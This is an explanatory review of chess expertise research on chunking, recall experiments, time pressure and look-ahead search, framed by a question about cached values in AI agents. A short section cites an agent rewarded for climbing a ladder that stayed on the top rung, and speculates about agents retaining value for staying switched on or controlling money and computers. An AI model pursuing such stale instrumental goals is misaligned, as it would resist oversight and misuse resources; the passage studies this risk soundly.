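# Chunking, intuition and automatized skill in human experts, and what they suggest about cached values in AI agents

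## The question and the terms it needs

Expertise research is the psychological study of how people such as chess masters, physicians, firefighters and typists become very good at what they do, and how they then differ from beginners. A good deal of its evidence suggests that competence rests partly on stored links between familiar patterns and what to do about them, so that an expert recognizes an answer that a beginner has to work out. Other evidence indicates that experts think further ahead and more carefully than beginners. How these findings fit together matters for understanding how skill changes thinking, and it has lately interested people who study the goals of AI systems.

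In 2015 an interviewer asked Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, what he sees when he looks at a board. In the interview, which Chess.com transcribed under the title *Magnus Carlsen*, he says that a computer goes through all the possibilities many moves deep, while he mostly has to see the right possibilities and judge them correctly. He can be in the middle of deciding and suddenly make a move, and he says of such moves, "I really don't know why I did that."

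He also says that he can calculate many moves ahead if he needs to, which suggests that he doesn't always just see the answer. In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, also titled *Magnus Carlsen*, he says he is good at short lines of two to four moves but really bad at chess exercises, which require deep calculation. He looks a few moves ahead and then, because there are soon too many branches to follow, judges the resulting position mostly by knowledge and intuition. In a complicated position, he finds ten or fifteen minutes of this worthwhile. So he seems to use stored judgment first to suggest moves worth considering and later to evaluate the resulting positions, with deliberate calculation in between.

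Does greater competence mean relying more on stored judgments and less on thinking things through? Carlsen's testimony cannot settle this, because he is one player and says himself that part of the process is subconscious. The question is also unclear, and a few terms help to separate its parts.

### Terms for what experts store and what they work out

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about now. A shopper adding up prices keeps the running total there, and can lose it when a neighbour stops to chat. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen says that during a long think he sometimes works out a line of moves, forgets it, and realizes a couple of moves later that he had already calculated the position in front of him.

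A chunk is a group of elements stored in long-term memory and recognized as one unit. Few people could repeat the digits 194519692001 after a single glance, but someone who sees them as the years 1945, 1969 and 2001 has only three things to remember. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) estimated the capacity of short-term memory, roughly what is here called working memory, at about five chunks. They reasoned that a master who can rebuild a position of twenty or more pieces after a five-second look must be taking in the pieces four or five at a time. On their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the chunk's contents in long-term memory. Practice can therefore multiply what a person takes in at a glance without enlarging working memory.

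A schema is an organized body of knowledge about a type of situation, including what to do in it. A frequent traveller who lands in an unfamiliar airport expects passport control, then baggage, then customs, and has a passport ready before anyone asks. A chunk lets the traveller recognize a thing, and a schema supplies the expectations and actions that go with it.

Automaticity is performance that needs little attention and is hard to stop once triggered. Haith and Krakauer (2018), in *The multiple effects of practice*, point out that a first drive can feel overwhelming, while an experienced driver can easily chat with a passenger. In a car with the steering wheel on the other side, the same driver may reach toward the door to change gear. A whole skill seldom becomes automatic, though. Du, Krakauer and Haith conclude that particular components of a skill become automatic, which makes performance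 faster but somewhat less flexible. For example, a touch typist on a foreign keyboard hits wrong keys by habit but may still choose every word with care.

Look-ahead search means imagining possible moves and replies before choosing. People also do it when they consider raising a sore subject with a relative and imagine how she will respond and what they would say next. The possibilities multiply quickly. Suppose each chess player has thirty legal moves at every turn. Two moves by each side then give 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences, more than anyone can go through in ten minutes. A searcher has to ignore most of the branches and stop early on the rest, and both require judgment that the search itself does not supply.

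That judgment is often a cached value, a stored estimate of how good a state or action is, used without working out the consequences again. The term comes from computing, where a cache is memory reserved for fast retrieval. The alternative is recomputation, which means working out an action's consequences at the moment of choice. For example, a shopper who compared two supermarkets years ago, found one ten dollars a week cheaper, and has gone there ever since is relying on a cached value, "the cheap one." If she compared this week's prices at both shops, she would be recomputing.

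The two methods fail in different ways. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes cached values as replacing computation with memory. Looking one up takes almost no effort, whereas recomputation soon overloads attention and working memory as the chain of consequences grows. But a cached value records past payoffs, and only direct experience changes it. If the shopper reads in the newspaper that the cheap supermarket has raised its prices, recomputation reflects the news immediately, while the cached value doesn't change until she has paid the new prices herself. Psychologists based the devaluation test on this difference. They remove the payoff of a trained action and check whether the action continues.

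Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, has a simple rule for how experience changes a cached value:

new value = old value + α × (payoff just received − old value)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. When one action leads to others, the rule also counts the stored value of the next situation as part of the payoff, so the learner need not wait for the end of the chain to update. Suppose the shopper's stored value is $10 a visit, the true saving has dropped to zero, and α is 0.1. The estimate falls to $9 after one visit and $8.10 after two, and it is still about $4.78 after seven. A shopper who recomputes gets to zero on the first comparison. People mix the two methods, and Dolan and Dayan review several experiments in which a blend of them fits people's choices best.

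A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something a person wants for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, eating them is a terminal goal. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it is an instrumental goal. Her choice is the same either way, so it takes a change in circumstances to tell the cases apart. For example, if a healthy ice cream became available, Alice would switch to it only if she had been eating vegetables for her health.

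A cached instrumental value is a cached value for something that acquired its value by leading to something else. The shopper's preference for her supermarket is one, because the shop mattered only for the money it saved. A stale value of this kind is easy to confuse with a terminal goal, since for a while either would keep her going to a shop that no longer saves her anything. Under the rule above, though, the stale value fades, and after forty visits the estimate is down to about fifteen cents. If she is still loyal by then, either something other than the stored estimate keeps her there or she has come to like the shop for its own sake.

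### Storage, deliberation and letting go

The question about Carlsen combines three quantities that a researcher would have to measure separately: how much a person has stored, how much they deliberate when choosing, and how quickly they drop a stored value when it stops giving good results. For the shopper, these are the number of shops and products on which she has a settled opinion, the time she spends comparing before she buys, and the number of overpriced trips she makes before she switches. In a computer program, they would be the size of the table of values, the depth of the search and the learning rate α, and a programmer could change any of them without changing the others.

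Whether speed, ease and inflexibility increase together in people is an empirical question, and there is a respectable argument that they do. Haith and Krakauer start from the idea that practice stores the results of computations a person has made many times. Looking up a result is faster and takes less effort than computing it, but it fails when the task changes, so all three should grow at about the same rate. If this account were complete, the most practised people would also be the most rigid. But Haith and Krakauer point out that researchers have rarely measured all three in the same experiment, and they explain why the three may not always increase together.

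Their example is a driver at a red light. The light gives the driver the goal of stopping the car, and that goal calls for pressing the brake. Practice could store either link. A driver who has stored the link from light to goal would cope with a car whose pedals were swapped, but would keep stopping at red even if the law changed and green now meant stop. A driver who has stored the link from goal to pedal would adapt to the new law but have trouble with the new car. Both drivers respond quickly, but each is inflexible about a different step. Practice can also store the supporting work without storing the choice itself. Haith and Krakauer cite an experiment by Economides and colleagues in which people had to plan a sequence of choices while doing a second task. The second task interfered with their planning at first, but after practice they managed both. Their choices still followed the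 goal, so planning had become less effortful without the choices becoming habitual.

Chess offers similar hints. Chase and Simon report that Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, but better ones. This would mean that masters differ from weaker players greatly in what they have stored and little in how much they search. Carlsen says in the 2015 interview that computers have made chess less dogmatic. He says top players used to avoid moves that looked ugly, but now they calculate such moves and play them if they work. This seems to be a case of very strong players demoting a stored judgment and recomputing instead, although computer analysis prompted the change and Carlsen does not say how long it took.

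Chess research also has an unusually exact measure of competence, the Elo rating, which rises when a player scores better than the ratings predict and falls when the player scores worse. According to the conversion table of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023), a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent in their games, counting a draw as half a win.

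No such scale exists for how readily an expert gives up a stored value, and much of the best-known evidence on expertise does not bear on it directly. Memory experiments measure storage, and studies of players short of time bear on how much they need to deliberate. Neither shows what the same people would do if the rules changed overnight, and an expert who answers in two seconds may or may not be slow to change the answer. Each later section therefore identifies which of the three quantities its studies measured.

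### The question about AI agents

People who study the goals of AI systems care most about whether an agent stops valuing something once it is no longer useful. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes many steps in pursuit of some goal, can end up pursuing a thing that was only ever useful as a step. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function gave credit for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The mistake there was in the reward, but an agent could fail in a similar way because of its own cached values, if it kept a high value for something that no longer served its goal. This is harmless with a ladder, but would be less so with staying switched on or with control over money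 and computers, which are useful for a great many goals. Researchers would therefore like to know what happens to cached instrumental values as agents become more capable. Capable agents might shed them, because an agent that can easily recompute what its actions lead to will notice when a stored value is out of date. Or they might come to depend on them more, because becoming capable consists partly in storing more values and relying on them with less checking.

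## Memory experiments with chess players

The best-known evidence that experts store patterns comes from a recall task. In a study published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot showed subjects unfamiliar positions from master games for two to fifteen seconds each, then asked them to set up each position on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), de Groot's grandmaster put 93 percent of the pieces on the right squares after two to five seconds. His weakest subject, a strong amateur, placed barely half of them correctly.

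Chase and Simon repeat de Groot's point that people could get more than 44 percent right just by setting up the average position from master games. Even a recall score of 50 percent therefore reflects both what players saw and what they already knew about where pieces usually stand.

### Three players and a two-second pause

Chase and Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories than other people by giving de Groot's task to a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Some positions came from published games, and others were game positions with the pieces scattered at random. After five seconds with a real middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. In endgames, which have fewer pieces and less structure, the master led the Class A player by only about one piece. On the random boards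 he had no lead, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

The master scored 62 percent on real middle-game positions, well below de Groot's masters. The master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others were taken from the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book he scored 81 percent, though the other two players also improved by about 15 points. He recognized four of the nine games within a second, but he recalled those positions only slightly better than the rest, at 83 percent versus 79 percent. So he seems to have relied more on familiar groups of pieces than on memories of particular games.

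Chase and Simon could not tell from recall scores where one chunk ended and the next began, so they used a copying task. The player copied a position onto an empty board beside it, looking back at the original as often as necessary, and was recorded on video. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart, while the gap averaged about three seconds when the player looked back between two pieces. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds as the boundary between chunks in the recall task, where there were no glances to count.

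The two-second cut-off could be arbitrary, so they tested it against the relations between pieces on the board. Two pieces can be related in several ways: one attacks or defends the other, they stand on neighbouring squares, or they share a colour or type. Pieces that followed each other within two seconds had several of these relations far more often than chance would produce. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as two picked at random. The pattern was the same in both tasks, which is good evidence that the pause marks a real boundary between chunks. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were very ordinary: chains of pawns, castled kings with their pawns, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

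The theory predicted the size of the chunks better than their number. In middle games the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner, as Chase and Simon expected. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. If everyone has the same short-term capacity, and experts differ only in how much they pack into each chunk, all three players should have recalled about the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might be organizing chunks into something larger, or filling in part of the board from general knowledge, but with only one master they could not tell.

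### The small advantage on random boards

Stronger chess players usually recall random positions better than weaker ones, although textbooks cite this work for the rule that experts lose their advantage when the material is random. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected thirteen experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in twelve of them, which would happen less than twice in a thousand tries if skill made no difference. The exception was the 1973 study, in which the master did worst.

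Stronger players recall more pieces from random positions, but the effect is so small that single experiments with a handful of players kept missing it. A player rated 400 Elo points higher recalls about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon considered whether masters just guess more, but in their experiments masters tended, if anything, to put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

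Gobet and Simon argue that chunking theory should have predicted masters' advantage on random boards. A random board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by accident, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. Their computer simulation behaved this way, recalling more of each random board as it learned more patterns from real games. Masters may also know the empty board better, including which squares are a knight's move apart. Gobet and Simon don't attribute the advantage to better memory in general, because the few studies of chess players outside chess found no such superiority. The textbook rule therefore needs only a modest correction, since most of the expert's advantage does depend on familiar arrangements.

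### Fifty thousand chunks, and whether they have addresses

The 50,000 chunks that popular accounts often credit to a chess master are an extrapolation from a computer simulation rather than a count. In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program, MAPP, that recognized stored patterns on a board and kept pointers to them in a small short-term memory. It recalled positions better than Class A players and worse than masters. They then extrapolated that explaining a grandmaster's recall would take between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, a range that later writers shortened to 50,000. Simon and Chase compared this estimate to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker.

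The estimate is bound to be rough. In later simulations, Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, found that recall follows the logarithm of the number of chunks:

percentage recalled = a + b × log(number of chunks)

With a formula like this, recall rises by a fixed amount each time the number of chunks is multiplied by a fixed factor. If ten times as many chunks adds 20 percentage points, an error of 10 points in a master's score changes the estimated number of chunks by a factor of about three, and masters' average scores in these studies have ranged from 62 to 93 percent.

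The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this figure was far too high. He argued that one chunk, such as "bishop defended by pawn", might represent the same group of pieces in either colour and anywhere on the board. If so, he estimated, as few as 2,500 chunks could account for the recall results.

Gobet and Simon used mirror images of chess positions to test whether chunks record the squares pieces stand on or only the relations between pieces. Reflecting a position preserves every attack and defence between the pieces and, apart from rare complications with castling, leaves the position as good for each side as before. Reflection should therefore affect recall only if chunks record squares. In that case, swapping left and right should hurt recall most, because it moves a castled king and its pawns to the wing where players see such a group less often. Exchanging the two armies, so that White's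 arrangement becomes Black's, should hurt much less, because many patterns occur on both sides in ordinary play.

They first tried this on a program that had learned patterns, each tied to its squares, from several thousand grandmaster positions. Swapping left and right lowered its recall by about 11 percentage points. Then 25 players, from strong amateurs to masters, saw normal and reflected positions for five seconds each. The masters recalled about 77 percent on normal positions and 63 percent on reflected ones. Averaged over all the players, the loss was about 10 points, close to the program's. None of the players seems to have noticed what kind of change had been made.

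This is strong evidence against Holding's idea that chunks ignore location, but weaker evidence about colour. Swapping White and Black made no reliable difference to the human players, and the program, whose chunks did record colour, lost only about two points. The experiment therefore does not show whether human chunks include colour, and Holding might still be justified in halving the estimate. Refuting his argument for 2,500 also does not establish the figure of 50,000, which still depends on a simulation and an extrapolation, although the main reason for thinking it grossly inflated is gone.

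### Holding's other objections and the template theory

Holding also argued that chunks of a few pieces are too small to contain the plans and judgments that masters talk about. His other main objection concerned the speed of storage. Chunking theory held that players keep a briefly seen position in short-term memory, because five seconds is too little time to learn much that is new. Any later task that occupies short-term memory should therefore erase the position. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds before recalling a position, in some conditions while doing a distracting task. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 percent. It fell only slightly even when they had to find the best move in a different position.

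Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, concede both points and reject the rest of Holding's case. Their remedy is template theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and open slots for the details that vary. When a master recognizes the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, a standard opening system, the template already supplies most of the position, and only a few slots need filling. Creating a new chunk takes about eight seconds, while filling a slot takes about one second or less. Learning a template may take hours, so weaker players should have few. A master who has to remember several boards in a row can keep one template for each.

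The theory, which had been revised to fit known results, also made a new prediction that masters' largest chunks would be much bigger than those Chase and Simon reported in 1973. The 1973 figures were already doubtful because Chase and Simon's master was playing little chess at the time, and their players picked up several pieces at once, so the size of a hand may have limited the size of a chunk. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the copying and recall tasks with 26 players, who placed each piece on a screen with a mouse.

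The results again supported the two-second boundary. After a correction for the time spent moving the mouse, about 80 percent of pieces placed within a glance followed the previous piece in under two seconds, against about 1 percent of pieces placed after a fresh look. On real positions the masters recalled 92 percent of the pieces, the experts (the level just below) 57 percent and the Class A players 32 percent. The masters' largest chunk in a position averaged about 17 pieces, compared with a typical 5 for the 1973 master. The awkward difference in the number of chunks recalled also nearly disappeared, falling to less than one between masters and Class A players.

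Seventeen pieces is most of a middle-game position, and they may not all belong to one chunk. A fluent master might recall several chunks so quickly that no two-second pause appears between them. Gobet and Simon also identified chunk boundaries by counting the relations between neighbouring placements, and this method agreed with the pauses for 74 percent of the pieces that players recalled from real games. That is good agreement, but the boundaries of any particular large chunk could still be wrong.

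Other results suggest that players can do without templates on a single board. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma built positions by combining quarters from four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. No template for the whole board could fit, yet players recalled these positions about as well as real ones. The mirror-image study also only weakly supported the prediction that reflection would shrink the largest chunks. The stronger evidence for templates comes from the interference results and from players who recall four or five boards in a row. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, researchers still debate how experts gain their advantage in recall.

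### From remembering a position to choosing a move

These experiments all measure what players remember, and players don't have to choose a move in any of them. A person could know every pattern on the board without knowing what to do about any of them. Chase and Simon link memory to skill by also claiming that recognizing a chunk brings plausible moves to mind. Gobet and Simon add that a large chunk can also bring plans and a partial evaluation of the position. If they are right, a chunk comes with something like a cached value.

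Recall can improve for reasons that have little to do with playing well. Gobet describes a subject whom he and Simon trained in a memory technique that used associations with famous players. This subject could recall up to nine boards in a row with better than 70 percent accuracy. The theory's estimates also suggest that patterns are a small part of what a master learns. At eight seconds per chunk, learning 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours if the learner forgot nothing, while Simon and Chase estimated that expertise takes about 10,000 hours. On Gobet's account, players spend part of the remaining time building templates and linking patterns to moves and plans, which a recall test does not measure.

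More than half of the 1973 master's chunks contained chains of pawns, and Holding objected that pawn structures suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that whole books teach players how to handle particular pawn structures, including where the other pieces belong. Players who think aloud also often comment on pawns. This evidence shows that pawn structures can guide the choice of a move, but not how often they do.

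In 1982, Holding and R. I. Reynolds tested the link more directly, using semi-random positions and players ranging from novices to experts. The stronger players did not recall these positions better after a few seconds' view, but they searched more effectively for the best move. Gobet and Simon answer that recognition continues during look-ahead search. A player imagines a move, sees familiar patterns in the resulting position, and gets further ideas from them. A test of recall for the starting position would not measure this later recognition.

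That reply is reasonable, but if players can handle a position well without recalling it well, then masters' excellent recall of real positions doesn't prove that chunks supply their moves. Gobet and Simon accept a version of this in their mirror-image study, where they note that tasks other than recall would be needed to find out what responses the patterns evoke. Mirrored positions would suit such a task, because the best move in the reflection is the reflected best move. A player who worked everything out afresh should find it as easily as the original, while a player who relied on moves stored with particular squares should do worse.

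Some evidence that strong players find moves by recognizing familiar patterns comes from studies of players choosing moves. De Groot's masters often saw a reasonable move within seconds of seeing a position. Further tests measure how well strong players do when they have little time and how far ahead they look when they have plenty. Saariluoma gave players problems that had both a short, unusual route to checkmate and a longer, stereotyped one, and they tended to choose the longer one. Calculation alone would be unlikely to favour the slower win, so the players were probably recognizing a familiar pattern, which in these problems led them to the worse move.

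## Chess with little time and with plenty

A strong player can recognize a pattern in a second or two, but calculating several moves ahead can take minutes. Researchers can therefore separate recognition from search, at least roughly, by limiting how long players can think. With five seconds for a move, a player can still use every pattern learned in twenty years of practice but has little time to search. Strong players should play nearly as well in a hurry if chess skill is mostly recognition, and noticeably worse if search matters a lot.

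These studies measure how much players need to deliberate, not how readily they drop a stored judgment. They also depend on how one defines playing "nearly as well", and much of the dispute is about that definition.

### Masters in a hurry

In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had three masters and three weaker club players play some games at about five seconds a move and others at about two minutes. Grandmasters graded the moves, and only the club players' moves got worse in the fast games. But Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out that the grades showed no difference between the two groups in the slow games, although the masters' ratings implied that they should win almost every time. Grades that missed a gap that large could easily have missed a decline in the masters' play in the fast games too.

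Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied simultaneous matches that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against national teams of four to eight masters or grandmasters. A player with three minutes a move against one opponent has about thirty seconds against six. Kasparov's rating was 2750, and in these matches he performed like a player rated 2646. Gobet and Simon considered this a small loss and concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than looking ahead at this level.

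Van Harreveld and colleagues, whom Vidulich and Tsang cite, replied that losing 104 points would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about sixtieth. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2646 should score only about 36 percent against one rated 2750. The loss is therefore large as a measure of how much a world champion benefits from thinking time, but it is a small part of the 850 points that separate Kasparov from a strong amateur rated 1900.

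The figure is also uncertain. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), Gobet added four more matches and reported a median performance of 2682, but the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points. Thirty seconds also allows some calculation, so the matches did not remove search completely. Switching between six positions is a burden too, and it may have lowered Kasparov's performance apart from the effect of searching less.

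### What a high correlation leaves open

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analyzes records of blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. Burns reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition explain most differences in skill, blitz results should closely match players' ratings. Blitz performance did match ratings closely, accounting for 64 to 81 percent of their variance across three samples. Burns accepts that search is important but attributes most of the difference between players to fast processes.

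A correlation of this kind does not measure how much worse people play when they hurry. Suppose four players rated 2600, 2400, 2200 and 2000 in slow chess play blitz at the level of 2300, 2100, 1900 and 1700. Their blitz results would predict their slow ratings perfectly, even though each played 300 points worse in blitz.

The correlation could also be high because the same people tend to be good at both recognition and search. Suppose that skill in slow chess is the sum of these two abilities, that they vary equally from player to player, and that blitz measures only recognition. If the correlation between the two abilities is ρ, then

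share of variance in slow skill that blitz accounts for = (1 + ρ) / 2

In a hypothetical population where search and recognition contribute equally to skill, blitz would account for half the variance in skill even if the two abilities were unrelated. If their correlation, ρ, were 0.62, which is plausible if practice improves both, blitz would account for 81 percent. Burns's highest figure is also 81 percent, so that figure is compatible with search mattering as much as recognition.

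Both examples assume that blitz leaves no time for calculation, which Chang and Lane (2016) dispute in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*. They compared how long players rated 1600 to 1699 and players rated 2300 to 2397 took over each move. Five minutes for a game averages only a few seconds a move, but players, especially the stronger ones, saved time on most moves and used it on a few. According to Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, they sometimes took more than a minute and a half, 30 percent of their time for the game, over a single move. The stronger players also blundered less, and their blunders usually took deeper calculation to spot. So blitz results partly reflect how well people calculate and how well they choose when to do it.

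In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) compared games played under different time limits, using data from an online chess server and from world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. If weaker players depended on search and stronger players on recognition, time pressure should have hurt the weaker players more, and the favourite should have won more reliably. Van Harreveld and colleagues conclude that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

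That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Everyone makes more accidental mistakes in a hurry, which makes results less predictable whatever the players' skill consists of. At one second a move, even a large difference in skill might have little effect on the result. Still, the finding counts against the view that strong players hardly need to search.

### Counting the mistakes

Chess programs can measure how much a move worsens a player's position, using the value of a pawn as the unit. In 2003 Chabris and Hearst used a program to find mistakes of about 1.5 pawns or more in games between top grandmasters. The grandmasters made 5.02 such blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes a move, and the same players made 6.85 when they had less than thirty seconds.

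Chabris and Hearst called this difference substantial. Gobet replied that it is hard to say whether it is. Blunders became 36.5 percent more common, but because they are rare, this amounts to fewer than two extra blunders in 1,000 moves. He also objected that top players usually lose through accumulated small errors, which a count of large blunders misses. The statistical test also assumed that blunders are independent, although one blunder can make the next more likely.

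Extra time adds very little depth to a search. If a player considers three moves at every turn, looking one turn further ahead means examining three times as many positions. With a sixth of the time, the player can examine a sixth as many positions, which shortens the look-ahead by only about 1.6 turns. A player who relied heavily on search could therefore lose most of the available time and still see almost as far. So Gobet's most interesting argument, that cutting the time by a factor of six should have done more damage than it did if search were the key to skill, doesn't follow. Gobet is more convincing when he says that, without a theory that predicts how large the loss should be, a 36.5 percent increase can't decide the matter.

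Vidulich and Tsang counted every move that was worse than the program's choice, so their study doesn't miss small errors. In 1998 and 1999 the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee hosted a blitz tournament alongside its slow one, and twenty grandmasters played in both. Vidulich and Tsang compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents, one played at an average of three minutes a move and the other at 7.5 seconds. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 pawns in the slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. The players erred on 27 percent of moves in blitz, compared with 20 percent in the slow games, and their errors were larger. In the slow games, the losers gave away an average of 0.39 pawns a move and the winners 0.15, so an increase of 0.18 is large enough to matter.

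This is the best evidence so far that even the strongest players need time to think. It doesn't show that thinking makes them stronger than other people, because the study included no weaker players whose losses could be compared. Vidulich and Tsang say their findings are inconsistent with the view that intuition is the primary basis of expertise, but that view is about how experts differ from others, which a study of grandmasters alone can't test.

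They also examined eleven world championship matches among seven champions, using published reports of the time spent on each move. Each player had to make forty moves in 150 minutes. Players spent more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20 and less than two minutes a move on moves 36 to 40, and their errors grew steadily as move 40 approached. Right after move 40, when they received more time, they slowed down and their errors fell sharply. The positions may also have become simpler by then, but the sudden improvement suggests that time pressure had contributed to the errors.

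The champions' quick moves were usually good. Moves that took less than a minute worsened the player's position less on average than slower moves, except just before the deadline. This suggests that the champions could tell which positions needed thought, and that they got into trouble when they didn't have time for it. It doesn't mean that thinking made their moves worse, since players think longest about the hardest positions. Some of the quick moves may not have been intuitive, because a player can prepare a reply while the opponent is thinking.

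The difficulty of the position may matter more than either skill or time. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes research in which errors depended mostly on how many of the available moves were mistakes. Time pressure made almost no difference unless players had less than ten seconds for the move. The blitz games at Wijk aan Zee averaged 7.5 seconds a move and were mostly below that limit, which may partly explain why the grandmasters' losses there were so clear.

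### The first move that comes to mind

*Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes an experiment that Klein and three colleagues published in 1995. Sixteen skilled players thought aloud about four difficult positions, and the researchers noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves in these positions acceptable. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 were acceptable, compared with about 10 if they had chosen at random.

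Klein, who had developed a similar account of decisions by fire commanders, was testing whether experienced people think of a workable option first. The experiment supports that claim. But beating random choice is easy in chess, because many legal moves give away a piece. More than a third of the first moves were unacceptable, so these players still had good reason to keep thinking.

In 2012, Moxley and colleagues tested whether thinking longer helped chess players choose better moves. They gave a stronger group (average rating 2194) and a weaker group (average rating 1836) five minutes for each position, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the final choice. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea more often than the weaker players in easy positions (73 versus 50 percent),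 but not in difficult ones (22 versus 25 percent).

Chassy and colleagues object that players in experiments like this one usually spend a couple of minutes getting to know the position before proposing a move, so the first move they mention isn't purely intuitive. If they are right, Moxley's result is stronger, because further thought improved on a first move that had already benefited from some thought.

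To measure intuition more directly, Chassy and colleagues showed 63 strong players chess positions for five seconds each and asked who was winning. These judgments are close to what this report calls cached values. The players answered on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers compared their answers with a computer's. World-class players were off by an average of 1.17 steps, and candidate masters, the weakest group, by 1.58. Players' ratings accounted for 44 percent of the variance in error.

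Better players therefore do make better instant judgments, but the judgments were still quite rough. All seven verdicts were equally common in the test, so someone who always answered "equal" would have been off by an average of 1.71 steps. The candidate masters did only slightly better than that, and even the world-class players were usually about a step away from the right answer. A player relying on such judgments alone would often misjudge a position that a few minutes of calculation would clarify.

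In 2003 Johnson and Raab proposed the "take the first" heuristic, a rule for when to trust a first idea. On their account, experienced people think of options roughly in order of quality, so they can consider a few and choose the first. This works only if a person's first idea is usually better than the later ones.

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested the heuristic on 34 chess players in three groups, with average ratings of 1659, 2227 and 2506. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, with the help of a chess program, had scored the possible moves from 1 to 5. The two weaker groups chose better moves after the extra time, but the strongest group did not. Only the strongest group's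 first ideas were reliably better than their second and third.

These results fit the heuristic, but they come from ten masters and four positions. With so few decisions and a five-point scale, a modest benefit from thinking could easily have gone unnoticed. The difference in how much each group gained from extra time was only a trend. The masters listed slightly more candidates than the others, although the researchers had expected fewer, based on the heuristic.

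Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 mostly weaker players, using the same positions and time limits. The first idea was slightly better than later ones on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Players kept their first move in 37 percent of cases. Raab and colleagues conclude that the heuristic becomes reliable only at higher skill levels, which agrees with the earlier study. If so, players can rely on their first idea only after they have practised enough that good moves come to mind before bad ones.

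They also say that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. On the grandmasters' five-point scale, moves scored 2.32 after 15 seconds and 2.93 after the extra time. As in the earlier study, stronger players tended to list more candidates, so finding a good move quickly apparently doesn't make people less inclined to look for others.

A much larger sample suggests that extra thinking time helps stronger players less, but still helps them. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) collected about 25,000 moves that online players had made in two positions. In one position, the move that looked best at first glance was the best, and extra time didn't improve people's choices. In the other, players had to calculate to find the best move, and weaker players chose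 much better moves when they had more time. Stronger players already chose quite good moves in games with one minute for each side, but they also improved with more time. Players pick their own time limits online, so those in the slow games may have differed from those in the fast ones, but the sample is large enough to detect gains that an experiment with ten masters would miss.

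## How far ahead stronger players look

Weak and strong players both choose better moves when they have more time, presumably because they use it to calculate. This doesn't show whether stronger players calculate further ahead. For decades, researchers studied that question mainly by asking players to think aloud while they chose a move.

Researchers count look-ahead in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a player who imagines her own move, the reply and her next move has looked three plies ahead. Depth in plies measures how far ahead a player deliberates, but not how much she has stored in memory or how readily she drops a stored judgment.

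### Players thinking aloud

De Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players. His grandmasters also looked about as far ahead as his experts, though they decided sooner, and players at both levels seldom examined more than a hundred positions. Holding objected that five grandmasters and five experts were too few to reveal a difference (Gobet and Charness, 2006, *Expertise in Chess*). The experts were also strong players, roughly 600 Elo points above the average.

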